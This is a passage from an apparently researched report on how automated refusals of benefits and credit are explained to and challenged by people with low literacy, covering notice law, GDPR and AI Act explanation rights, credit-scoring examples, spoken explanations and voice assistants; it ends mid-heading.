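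In 2015, the economists Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli published a randomised trial they ran with the US tax authority. They varied the letters sent to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit for low earners despite an earlier letter. Simpler letters and a more prominent statement of the benefit led more people to claim, while attempts to reduce stigma did not. The trial measured claims rather than appeals. Its participants had filed tax returns, alone or with help, so it is better evidence about people who find official letters confusing than about people who cannot read them at all.

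### Text messages and online accounts

Agencies increasingly replace letters with text messages, which are cheap and arrive at once. A single message holds 160 characters in the Latin alphabet, but usually only 70 in a script such as that of Telugu, the main language of Telangana. The four pieces of information can fit in one English message of 136 characters: "Your ration card stops on 1 May. Our records show you own a car. If this is wrong, call 1800 555 or visit the ration office by 20 April." A Telugu version would probably need two or three messages.

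A delivery report shows that a phone received the message, but if several people share the phone, the right person may never see it. People who cannot read can carry a letter to a neighbour or an office, but they can show someone a text message only while they have the phone. A recorded call may suit them better than either.

An online account is a weak way to give notice, because the person sees the message only after logging in. If a 30-day deadline starts when the agency posts the decision, someone who borrows a phone every two months to log in can miss it without being careless. An account is a good place to keep a copy of the decision if the agency also notifies the person through a channel that reaches them.

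### Whether an unread notice counts

The main argument for counting a notice from the day it is sent is that an agency can prove it sent a letter but can rarely prove that the recipient understood it. If the time limit for contesting a decision started only once the person understood the letter, the agency could never be sure the decision was final, and people could keep receiving a payment by leaving their post unopened. Agencies that send millions of letters also cannot test how well each recipient reads.

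The opposing argument is that notice is meant to give people a chance to object. A blank page would not count as notice, and a printed page conveys little more to a woman who cannot read. The agency chose to write, and it can choose another form far more easily than she can learn to read. Defenders of the sending rule can reply that she could ask someone to read it to her. That is often true, though she may not find a reader before the deadline.

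The US Supreme Court requires a method of notice that is reasonably likely to inform the person, but does not require proof that it did. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), however, the Court held that when a state learns that its letter was returned unclaimed, it must take further reasonable steps, where practicable, before selling the person's house over unpaid taxes.

The same reasoning could apply to literacy. A thumbprint in place of a signature on the application form, or a note that a relative filled it in, is a sign that a letter may not inform the applicant, much as a returned envelope is. It would be reasonable to expect the agency to call or visit in those cases, and to accept an ordinary letter otherwise.

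Many people cannot read but have nothing in their file that shows it, and for them the deadline for challenging a decision matters more than the letter. An agency could let a decision take effect on the day stated in the notice and still accept a late challenge from someone who shows that they learned of it only when a shop turned them away. Late challenges would make budgets somewhat less predictable, but an unread letter would no longer make a wrongful refusal permanent.

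## The right to an explanation, tested on credit scoring

A notice tells a refused person which condition they failed. Some laws entitle the person to learn more, such as which facts the system used and how those facts led to the refusal. Credit scoring is a hard test of these rights because the company that calculates a score is often not the lender that refuses the loan, and companies treat their scoring methods as trade secrets.

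### The European right to meaningful information

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people ask an organisation what it does with their data. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and likely consequences. The organisation has to use plain language, and the person can ask to hear the information instead of reading it. The right is tied to Article 22, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In many cases, Article 22 also lets the person demand human intervention.

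For years, credit agencies could argue that these rules didn't apply to them because they only calculated scores and left the loan decisions to banks. The banks couldn't explain a calculation they had never seen, so borrowers got no explanation from either.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed most of this gap in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, adds that the ruling did not settle how much the agency must then explain. A bank whose staff weigh the score against payslips and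 an interview may also be able to argue that it does not draw strongly on the score, and a refused borrower cannot check whether that is true.

The question of how much to explain reached the Court through a mobile phone contract worth 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts. She asked for the logic behind the assessment and did not get it. The Court ruled in February 2025, and its press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), gives the main points:

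- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation.
- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.
- A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude such information as a general rule.

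According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on banking law, the company must explain its algorithm but need not disclose it. This is sensible for a person who reads poorly, since a page of formulas would be useless to her.

The customer first went to the Austrian data protection authority, and a court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. She still had to ask another court to enforce that decision, and this court asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice. Few people would go through all this over 120 euros a year, and hardly anyone who couldn't read the papers would be able to. The CJEU's ruling helps later borrowers mainly if agencies follow it without a lawsuit, or if a regulator makes them.

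Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which may be more useful than an explanation for finding mistakes. This right does not depend on showing that software made the decision alone. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde and CRIF* (2023), a case about an agency that supplies information on creditworthiness, the CJEU ruled that the copy must be a "faithful and intelligible" reproduction of all the person's data, according to Agence Europe's *According to Court of Justice of EU, right to receive a copy*.

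### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human takes part in the decision. *Article 86* lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The system must be one that the act lists as high-risk, and the decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, which for a loan means the lender. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly covers refusals that fall outside the GDPR's right because a bank employee took part.

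The right's start date is 2 August 2026, but people may not be able to use it yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk, and the duties of those who make and use them, now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change its start date. A borrower could therefore argue that the right already exists, but a lender could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

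Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended act also leaves out high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a scoring model in 2026 and doesn't change it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Organisations that supply or use systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

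In November 2024, a court in Sofia hearing a dispute between the telephone company Yettel and a customer asked the CJEU what a consumer can learn from a service provider under Article 86, according to the Official Journal's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (2025).

Article 86 also does not cover many decisions relevant to this subject. The act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce a result. A welfare eligibility check that adds up deposits and compares them with a limit probably does not qualify, so the woman with the funeral money could not rely on the article even in an EU country.

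### Reasons that come with the refusal

American law differs in that applicants receive much of the information without having to request it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not specific enough.

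When a lender refuses credit based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the notice to include further details that help the applicant look for a mistake. The notice must name the bureau that supplied the report and explain that the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In the first, from 2022, it explained that a lender can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not giving a reason. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the closest item on the bureau's sample form when that item doesn't reflect the real reason. Such guidance interprets the law without adding duties, and a regulator can withdraw it quickly. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew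 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, so withdrawing a circular doesn't remove it.

A typical reason on an American notice is "delinquent past or present credit obligations". This directs the applicant to the right part of her credit record but doesn't identify the loan. To find out which loan counted, she has to request the report, prove her identity and read several pages of entries. A person with low literacy may stop at any of these steps.

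Brazil, India, Kenya and South Africa give refused borrowers different pieces of the same information.

| Country | What a refused borrower can learn | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | On request, the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, including one about credit (General Data Protection Law, Article 20) | The company can withhold trade secrets, although the regulator may then audit it for discrimination |
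| India | A summary of the personal data an organisation processes (Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023) and a copy of one's credit report | The data act has no right to an explanation of an automated decision, and the 2025 timetable delays its access right until 2027 |
| Kenya | That software alone made the decision, and meaningful information about its logic (Data Protection Act 2019 and its 2021 regulations) | The duty covers only decisions without human involvement |
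| South Africa | On request, the dominant reason in writing, and the name and address of the credit bureau if a bad record counted (National Credit Act, section 62) | The borrower has to know that she can ask |

South Africa's act is the most useful of the four for someone whose record is wrong. When a person challenges an entry, the bureau must look for supporting evidence and remove the entry if it finds none. India's central bank instead uses compensation as an incentive to resolve complaints. Since April 2024, people have been entitled to 100 rupees for each day that a complaint about their credit record remains unresolved after 30 days. Both rules apply only if someone complains, and that person must first have seen the record.

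### A trader who shares her phone

Suppose a woman who sells vegetables applies for a small loan on a phone that she shares with her brother. He once borrowed from another lender through the same phone and missed a payment. The credit bureau matches records by phone number, and it attached his missed payment to her file. The new lender uses this formula, with invented numbers:

score = 480 + 40 × *m* + 2 × *h* − 90 × *d*

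Here *m* is the money she receives each month, in thousands, *h* is the number of months she has had her account, and *d* is the number of payments she missed in the past year. The lender approves anyone with at least 600 points.

She receives 3,000 a month and has had the account for 20 months. Her file shows one missed payment, so her score is

480 + 40 × 3 + 2 × 20 − 90 × 1 = 550,

and the lender refuses her. Without her brother's missed payment she would have 640 points and get the loan. The refusal is wrongful by the lender's own rule.

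Now suppose the lender sends a counterfactual explanation. She is 50 points short, and each extra thousand in monthly receipts adds 40 points, so she would need another 1,250 a month. The message reads, "You would qualify if you received 4,250 each month." This is true, but it hides the mistake by directing her attention to her sales, where nothing is wrong.

The counterfactual "you would qualify if you had no missed payment" would have served her better because it would have made her suspicious. But designers often restrict counterfactuals to changes that a person can still make, and nobody can undo a missed payment. Software that follows this principle leaves out the missed payment, which is the false information in her case. The advice could also fail even if she followed it. If she raised her receipts to 4,250 and her brother missed a second payment, her score would fall to 510.

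The table compares what she could do with different kinds of information.

| What she receives | Wording in her case | Whether she can find the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stock reason | "Your score is too low" | No |
| Formula | The equation above, with the cut-off | Not without the values in her file |
| Counterfactual explanation | "You would qualify if you received 4,250 each month" | No |
| Principal reason | "Missed payment in the past year" | Perhaps, if she is sure that she never paid late |
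| Record | "Loan of 2,000 taken on 3 March, payment due on 2 April not received" | Yes, because she knows that she took no loan in March |

The record is also the easiest of these to explain aloud. A clerk or neighbour can ask, "Did you borrow 2,000 in March?" and the applicant can answer without understanding credit scores.

This matters for how agencies apply the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The Court requires companies to show which data they used, and that would reveal the March loan. It says only that counterfactuals could be appropriate. An agency that sends only a counterfactual would give the trader the less useful of the two. Freiesleben and colleagues found the same weakness when they analysed explanations in general, and the trader's case shows that it appears even in a formula with three terms.

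Disclosure reduces the brother's privacy, since the trader learns about his debt. The lender can limit this by telling her the loan's amount and dates but not his name, which is enough for her to say that the loan is not hers. It should also avoid sending the details to the shared phone, where he may read the message first and delete it.

The case is harder if the brother used her identity number as well as the phone. Then the loan is in her name, and the bureau has copied the lender's record correctly. Disclosure still lets her find out what happened, but she would have to show that somebody else applied for the loan and received the money.

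### Borrowers who blame themselves

A right to an explanation helps only people who are willing to demand one. For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), Ramesh, Wang and colleagues interviewed 29 users of instant-loan apps in India and found that many did not think they were entitled to question the lender.

The apps use machine learning to decide on loans within minutes. They combine ordinary credit scores with data from the borrower's phone, such as its model, location and text messages about money. The participants, 16 men and 13 women, lived mainly in Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. Nineteen had low or lower-middle incomes, and all had lost income during the pandemic. The researchers interviewed them by phone or video in four languages, for 55 minutes on average.

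Many participants were grateful to the loan apps. Banks had asked for documents they did not have, moneylenders had harassed them, and relatives had refused or lectured them. An app that paid within five minutes, without a guarantor, seemed like a friend by comparison. One participant said an app had helped when everybody else had abandoned them, "so, we cannot find fault with the app".

Borrowers felt obligated out of gratitude. They accepted terms they had not read and paid fees that often took 20 to 25 per cent of the loan before they received it. They offered personal data as a pledge, much as they would have offered gold, and some thought that only a person who meant to cheat would object to sharing it. People who see their data as a pledge of honesty are unlikely to ask a lender to justify how it used that data.

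When something went wrong, participants tended to blame themselves. One woman who was confident that she deserved credit was refused it without a reason. "Maybe I made some mistake while typing," she said. She did not suspect the lender's data or model. Others were too ashamed to tell their friends, who might have suggested that the refusal was wrong. Another participant concluded that such apps were closed to people like them and stopped trying.

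Some lenders threatened borrowers or sent their photographs and details of their debts to all their contacts. Participants knew of these risks, yet very few criticised the apps.

The trader might react the same way. If the lender gives no reason, she may think she filled in the form badly. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a notice that names someone who can correct the record. Such a notice might help, although Ramesh and colleagues did not test one.

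The interviews show how these feelings can prevent a complaint, though not how common they are. The researchers recruited people who had used the apps, and several took part because they wanted to thank the lenders. People whom every app had refused would have had less reason to take part. The interviews also excluded people without a phone, and they took place before India tightened its rules. The central bank's digital lending rules, first issued in 2022 and consolidated in 2025, bar apps from reading contact lists and require lenders to appoint a complaints officer, but a borrower who thinks her own typing mistake caused the refusal has no reason to contact that officer.

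Ramesh and colleagues suggest spaces where borrowers can share bad experiences anonymously and make demands together, which fits their evidence that shame isolated borrowers. They imagine these spaces online, but a borrower who needs help filling in an app may do better at a savings group or market association where others have been refused in the same way.

### Whether explanations invite manipulation

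Lenders have a serious reason to keep their scoring methods secret. Suppose a lender finds that people who receive more money each month repay more often. Once it announces this, applicants can ask relatives for money and then return it. This raises their monthly receipts without making them better able to repay, so the score predicts repayment less well. The lender then makes more bad loans, or refuses more people and charges the rest more.

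Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put this objection into a model in which changing one's behaviour is costly and large changes are disproportionately so. In a simple version with one behaviour, an applicant who raises it by *x* gains *β* × *x* points and bears a cost worth (*c*/2) × *x*² points. The gain minus the cost is greatest at

*x* = *β* / *c*.

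People therefore manipulate a behaviour more if it carries many points (a high *β*) or is cheap to change (a low *c*).

The damage comes from differences in *c* between applicants. If *c* were the same for everyone, all scores would rise equally and the lender could raise its cut-off to match. In the trader's formula, *β* is 40 points for each extra thousand. An applicant with many obliging relatives might have a *c* of 40, add a thousand and gain 40 points. An applicant with the same business but no such relatives might have a *c* of 400, add only 100 and gain 4 points. The lender would then prefer the first applicant for a reason unrelated to repayment.

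The researchers tested the idea with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that imitated digital credit by recording how people used their phones and paying them rewards. To measure how hard each habit was to change, they first paid participants to change particular ones, such as making more calls. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and people manipulated texts more than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to manipulate than simple averages.

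Participants could then earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the rule. With ordinary machine-learning models, disclosing the rule reduced predictive performance by 23 per cent on average. The loss was about 8 per cent with a model the researchers designed to account for manipulation, which gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to fake.

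The objection is right that transparency has a drawback, but the experiment shows that a lender can greatly reduce it by designing for disclosure. The numbers may not hold for real lending, because nobody in the experiment received or repaid a loan, and a borrower who urgently needs money may try harder than someone playing for a small reward. People could also learn new tricks over several years.

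Secrecy does not prevent manipulation either. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving in a digital account. They also found more than 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score". People with good reading skills and an internet connection can find such advice, so a secret rule gives them an advantage over people with neither.

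Ramesh and colleagues interviewed borrowers in India. One guessed that loan apps offered women less, so she applied through her husband's phone. Another talked about lightening a photograph of their face to get past the app's checks. The lenders had explained nothing to either of them. Borrowing on somebody else's phone also creates the kind of mixed-up record that lost the trader her loan, so the lenders' secrecy can add to the errors that an explanation would help to find.

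The objection is about telling people how many points each behaviour earns. The trader only needs to see the entry for the March loan, which concerns the past, so she cannot change it by moving money or making calls. Lenders can keep their weights from applicants, subject to the checks in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, and still show every refused person the records that counted against them.

Some borrowers will claim that a brother took out a loan they took out themselves. The lender that made the loan can usually check, because it knows which account received the money.

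## Explanations given in speech and pictures

The trader whose brother missed a payment could find the mistake as soon as somebody read her the entry for the March loan. A spoken explanation states aloud what the decision was, which facts led to it and what the person can do next. It can take three forms:

- A person explains the decision at a counter, on a doorstep or by phone, and can answer questions.
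- An automated call plays a recording, or software reads out a text that includes the person's own details. Usually the listener can only press a key to hear it again.
- A conversational assistant turns the caller's speech into text, passes it to a language model, and reads the model's answer aloud. A language model is software that has learned to compose answers from huge amounts of text.

Under Article 12(1) of the GDPR, in *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, organisations normally answer in writing but may answer orally if the person asks and proves their identity by other means. The word "may" leaves open whether an organisation has to agree, although the same article requires it to provide information in an easily accessible form. People who cannot read also have to know that they can ask, so an agency could ask all applicants at the start whether they would rather hear its decisions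 than read them.

### What a listener can take in

People who hear an explanation can't reread it, so they have to remember it. Patients accurately recall less than half of what health professionals tell them, according to research cited in *Using the teach-back method to improve postpartum maternal-infant health among women*. A spoken explanation therefore has to be short, with few reasons and one clear next step.

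Giving only some of the agency's reasons for a decision can do harm, as Bismillah Bee's case showed. A speaker can first say how many reasons there are, then explain them one at a time and hand over the full list on paper.

The words and units also have to be familiar. In *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access*, C R, Voora and colleagues (2025) watched low-income workers in southern India use a government app that asked whether they lived in an "urban" or "rural" area. The workers found these words abstract and suggested "city" and "village". Similarly, an amount and a date, such as "200 on the twelfth of March", are easier to check than a percentage or a score.

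A human speaker does not always do better than a recording. For *We Are Tired of Explaining*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) arranged scripted calls to 20 community health workers in Rajasthan, with the caller raising worries about contraception. The workers most often left the worry unaddressed. Some went back to talking about health risks, and others promised help without saying what it would be. A clerk who repeats "your income is too high" to a woman asking which income is meant also leaves her question unanswered.

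### Asking the listener to repeat the message

In the teach-back method, a nurse or doctor explains something simply and asks the patient to restate it in their own words, without making them feel ashamed. The clinician corrects any misunderstanding and asks again until the patient has it right.

Most studies of teach-back are favourable, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. In the systematic review *Teach-back*, 95 per cent of the studies reported that the method was effective. This figure does not show how large the benefit was, and most of the studies tested patients immediately afterwards on what they had learned. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a more recent analysis of studies with adults, which found no consistent effect on knowledge. It found that patients became more confident and followed health advice better, but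 the certainty of these findings was low to very low.

Staff may also think they are using teach-back when they are not. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a 2019 study of doctors in training who believed they used it 60 per cent of the time. They actually used it 2.5 per cent of the time, which rose to 53 per cent after they were trained in the method.

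The method probably helps to catch misunderstandings about a refusal right away, since mishearing a deadline is much like mishearing a dose. But a person with 30 days to appeal has to remember the reason for the refusal and the deadline for weeks, and a test at the end of the conversation does not measure whether they will.

The motives differ too. A nurse and a patient both want the patient to take the right medicine, whereas an agency may save money if a refused applicant gives up. It could later argue that, by repeating the reason correctly, she had accepted the decision. Her answer should count only as evidence that she understood what the agency told her.

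### Pictures

Much of the research on pictures for people who read poorly concerns medicines. Dowse, Okeyo and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical indication pictograms for low literacy viewers*, tested ten pictograms, simple drawings that show what a medicine is for or warn of a side effect. The participants were 90 isiXhosa-speaking adults in Makhanda, South Africa, with at most 12 years of schooling. They understood 7.9 of the ten drawings on average, although the designers had made them for local people. Gutierrez, Patikorn and Anantachoti (2022), in *Evaluation of pharmaceutical pictogram comprehension among adults in the Philippines*, used an American standard that requires 85 per cent of people to understand a pictogram. The average in Makhanda was 79 per cent, so at least one of the ten drawings must have fallen short of that standard.

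A misunderstood picture can be worse than none. In *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information*, nearly 90 per cent of participants interpreted the pictograms correctly, whatever their health literacy. But many thought a drop of blood under a nose meant that they had to apply the medicine through the nose, when it meant that the medicine could cause bleeding. The study recommends adding a short text, which does not help someone who cannot read it. According to *A Pilot Study to Evaluate Pharmaceutical Pictograms in a Multispecialty Hospital*, the value of a pictogram depends largely on a health professional explaining it aloud.

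These results apply better to some parts of a refusal than to others. "We counted your sister's gift as income" involves a rule, a past event and a possible mistake, none of which is easy to draw. The next step is easier to show, with a photograph of the office and a calendar with the last day marked. Agencies would still have to test such pictures on people who cannot read, because a red cross over some banknotes, for example, could mean "we did not pay you" or "do not bring money".

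### Explaining a model to health workers

Researchers have also used pictures to explain the results of machine-learning models. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, tested such explanations with 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, India. All were women, 28 had at most a high-school education, and most had never heard of AI.

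Each woman used a mock-up of an app for diagnosing jaundice in newborns to photograph a yellow doll. The app displayed a diagnosis and highlighted parts of the body. The highlighting was a simplified version of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's result.

All 35 women struggled with the explanations, and only one could use the colour bar that served as a key. One woman mistook "95", the app's confidence in its diagnosis, for a body temperature. The researchers tried new colours, no colours, different image sizes and fuller labels, but each change helped a few participants at most.

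The women thought the highlighted areas were the parts of the baby with jaundice, but the highlighting showed which parts had influenced the app. This misunderstanding matters especially for contesting decisions, because a refused borrower could make the same mistake. If she hears that her phone bills counted most, she may conclude that they are too high, when the statement is about how much weight the lender's model gave them.

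The women also trusted the app too much. "A machine can never be wrong," one of them said, and when an explanation contradicted their intuition, they doubted their own knowledge of jaundice. Explanations tended to strengthen this trust. Sehgal and colleagues describe later research in which health workers preferred chatbot messages told as stories but relied on them uncritically in ambiguous cases. A refused applicant may also defer to a fluent spoken explanation, so it should include a warning that the records could be mistaken.

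Despite their confusion, the health workers wanted explanations they could understand. They hoped to learn from the explanations and use them to show families that the diagnosis was not arbitrary. The app's answers were fixed in advance, so the study could not test whether an explanation helps anyone catch a wrong result. The participants also had years of experience with jaundice, whereas few applicants know anything about how an agency assesses income.

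### Voice assistants for public benefits

People who receive benefits have asked for this kind of help. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), applicants for US food benefits described having to decipher the official language in decision letters. They expected a language model could explain a decision in terms of their circumstances.

C R and colleagues tested whether a voice assistant makes information about benefits easier to find. They asked 15 cleaners, guards and other workers on a university campus to find a suitable welfare scheme, using both the government's form-based app and an assistant they had built on GPT-4o. All 15 obtained a list of schemes from the assistant, in 49 seconds on average. Nine obtained one from the government app, in 118 seconds on average, and only two of them did so without help. The other six could not use the app because it had no Telugu version.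 This shows a large advantage for speech in a familiar language when finding a scheme, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone went on to apply.

In *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, Maurya (2026) compared six ways of asking ten questions of 315 women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. None had an undergraduate degree, and 38 per cent had no formal schooling.

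| How the women took the survey | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| A volunteer read from a paper form | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 51% |
| Voice on a web page | 68% |
| Automated phone call | 74% |
| Phone call with a conversational assistant that spoke slowly and respectfully | 83% |
| The same, with local dialect, a woman's voice and small sounds such as "hmm" | 89% |

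The differences are striking, but Maurya did not assign the women to the six groups at random. Each group also had only three or four volunteers, so one unusually good or bad volunteer could have changed a result. Several questions were about periods and contraception, which some women may have preferred not to discuss with a local volunteer. Debt and illiteracy can be embarrassing too, so the advantage may partly carry over to a call about a refusal.

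An assistant also has to understand the caller. Researchers measure this with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If speech recognition software transcribes "I did not work in March" as "I did work in March", the word error rate is one in six, or 17 per cent, but the meaning is reversed.

Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Voice of India*, tested 14 speech recognition systems on unscripted phone conversations in 15 Indian languages, with more than 36,000 speakers. The best system overall had an error rate of 5 per cent in Hindi, 20.9 per cent in Bhojpuri and 24.8 per cent in Maithili. For Chhattisgarhi speakers who had moved to Tamil Nadu, error rates reached 55 to 65 per cent. Short utterances were harder to recognise than long ones, which is a problem for benefits calls, where many answers are a single word or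 a date.

The errors then enter the form. FormBharo is a voice agent that enrols low-income mothers in an Indian health programme by asking them questions over the phone. Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026), in *FormBharo*, tested it on 960 simulated calls in Hindi. With perfect transcripts, the language model they chose for recording the answers got every field of the form right. With transcripts of real speech, it got 92.5 per cent right. If a call fills ten fields and the errors are independent, the chance of a form with no mistakes is

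0.925¹⁰ ≈ 0.46.

Real errors probably cluster in noisy calls and difficult names, so more than 46 per cent of the forms may have no mistakes. But one wrong digit in an identity number can cause a wrongful refusal, so the agent should read important answers back. The test also used scripted answers from five speakers, whereas real callers hesitate and correct themselves.

Companies and agencies publish much larger numbers, but these mostly count calls. Sarvam AI, an Indian company that sells voice systems, reports 1.55 million conversations for the government of Uttar Pradesh about family records and obstacles to linking ration cards. It does not report how many records the government corrected as a result. In the United States, 87 per cent of callers who answered a Social Security survey said staff had resolved their issue on first contact, according to a Fox News report on an official audit.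 The survey covered only callers who had reached an employee.

None of these evaluations counted completed applications or successful complaints. They are good evidence that people with little schooling can talk to such systems, at least in well-supported languages, but not that talking to them gets wrongful refusals corrected.

### Speech leaves no record

Someone who hears a reason over the phone has no record to show if an official at the appeals office gives a different one. A letter provides that record, and a helper can read it later if the recipient cannot.

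Some complaint services turn speech into a record. *ICT-Enabled Grievance Redressal in Central India* (Marathe, O'Neill and colleagues, 2016) examines a state helpline in Madhya Pradesh where operators write down spoken complaints. Callers get a text message with a complaint number and a date by which to expect an answer. An operator later calls back to ask whether the official's response was satisfactory. If nobody answers after several attempts, the helpline counts the complaint as resolved, which disadvantages people who share a phone. The paper compares the helpline with CGNet Swara, an independent service that records callers and publishes the recordings after a review. Publication puts pressure on officials, but a person with a complaint about debt or illness may not want it.

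An agency could keep a recording of each spoken explanation, or the exact text its software read out. It would give the person a case number on paper, which she or a helper could use to hear the explanation again. A reviewer could also use the record to hold the agency to its original reason. C R and colleagues found that an on-screen transcript helped people when the speech was unclear, so a printed copy is also useful.

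Assistants can also write down what the applicant says. The Australian tool Hear Me Out, described in *The Moving Frontier* (2026), takes an account in plain language, identifies the right complaints body and helps draft a formal complaint. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) presents a chatbot that helps Indian consumers prepare complaint letters. If such a tool accepts speech, it should read the draft aloud before sending it, because a misheard word becomes part of the applicant's statement and an agency can quote it against her.

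### A plausible reason that is false

Someone whose ration card has been cancelled may ask an AI assistant why. Even if the assistant cannot see her file, its language model can write a convincing answer from the general rules. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 cancellations are due to income and 40 to a car, a job or a death in the records. An assistant that always gave income as the reason would be right in 60 cases. It would send the other 40 people to collect payslips while the deadline approached, and they would have no way of knowing that it had guessed.

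Many assistants reduce errors through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages to answer from. Hear Me Out, Grahak-Nyay and the assistant tested by C R and colleagues all use it. Retrieval helps with questions about the rules, but a collection of rules does not contain the reason for a particular refusal. Jugalbandi, an early assistant for Indian villagers, had the same limitation. Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access* describes its connection to government departments' computers as still in the future.

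FormBharo's design suggests a remedy. Fixed rules check the answers and choose the next question, and the language model only phrases it. An agency could have ordinary software take the reason for the decision, the amounts and the deadline from the case file, and have a language model put them into everyday words. The software could then check that the figures in the answer match the file. If the assistant has no access to the file, it should tell the caller that it cannot give the reason and connect them to someone who can.

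An assistant that faithfully reports what is in a person's file will also repeat its errors. Telangana's records, for example, linked Bismillah Bee's husband to another man's car. An assistant can invite her to correct the record by asking, "Our records show a car in your husband's name. Is that right?" instead of stating, "Your husband owns a car." The agency also has to check who is calling before it reveals anything, or a neighbour could learn about the family's income.

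### One refusal letter in sixty seconds

Suppose the woman with the funeral money receives this letter, dated 4 April:

> Your application for the Household Support Grant in respect of March does not satisfy Regulation 14(2)(b), verified deposits being in excess of the prescribed means threshold. Requests for reconsideration must reach this office within 30 days of the date of this notice.

A clerk could tell her the following instead, after making sure that she is the one on the phone:

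> Hello, this is the grants office. We did not pay your grant for March. The income limit is 600 a month, and we counted 650. Your bank account received 450 on the first of March and 200 on the twelfth. We counted both payments as income. Our records can be wrong. If one of these payments was a gift or a loan, tell us by the fourth of May. You can call this number free, or come to the office beside the bus station. You do not have to write anything. Your case number is 4719, and you will get it on paper. Now please tell me in your own words why we did not pay, and what you can do.

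This explanation has about 120 words and takes roughly a minute to say at a calm pace. It leaves out the regulation number because she cannot use it, but the number belongs on the paper copy for anyone who helps her. The two payments were not in the letter, so the clerk needs her file to give this explanation.

She may answer, "You counted the money my sister sent for the funeral." The clerk can record this as her objection during the same call. If she says only that she earns too much, the clerk should explain the two payments again.

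An automated call cannot reliably assess a listener's spoken answer, especially in a language that speech recognition handles poorly. The call could end by letting the listener press one key to repeat the message or another to have a person call back.

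## Appeal channels that work without the internet

The clerk who explained why the woman had been refused funeral money told her she could object by calling a free number or visiting an office, without writing anything. Many agencies accept appeals only through a website or an app, so someone who can't use either may understand exactly what went wrong and still be unable to tell anyone who could correct it.

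An appeal channel is reachable if the affected person can use it to make a complete challenge before the deadline, with the money, skills and equipment they already have. The person must be able to:

- get there, or get through, at a cost they can afford
- use the channel without reading or writing more than they are able to
- prove their identity without, for example, a code sent to a phone they do not own
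- file the appeal and hand over evidence, instead of only receiving information
- come away with proof that they filed in time.

An appeal channel may exist but be out of reach for some people. An office may serve a whole district, but a farm worker who lives four hours away by bus may not be able to afford the trip. A free phone line fails the fourth condition if its staff can explain the rules but cannot record an appeal.

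### South Africa's online-only grant

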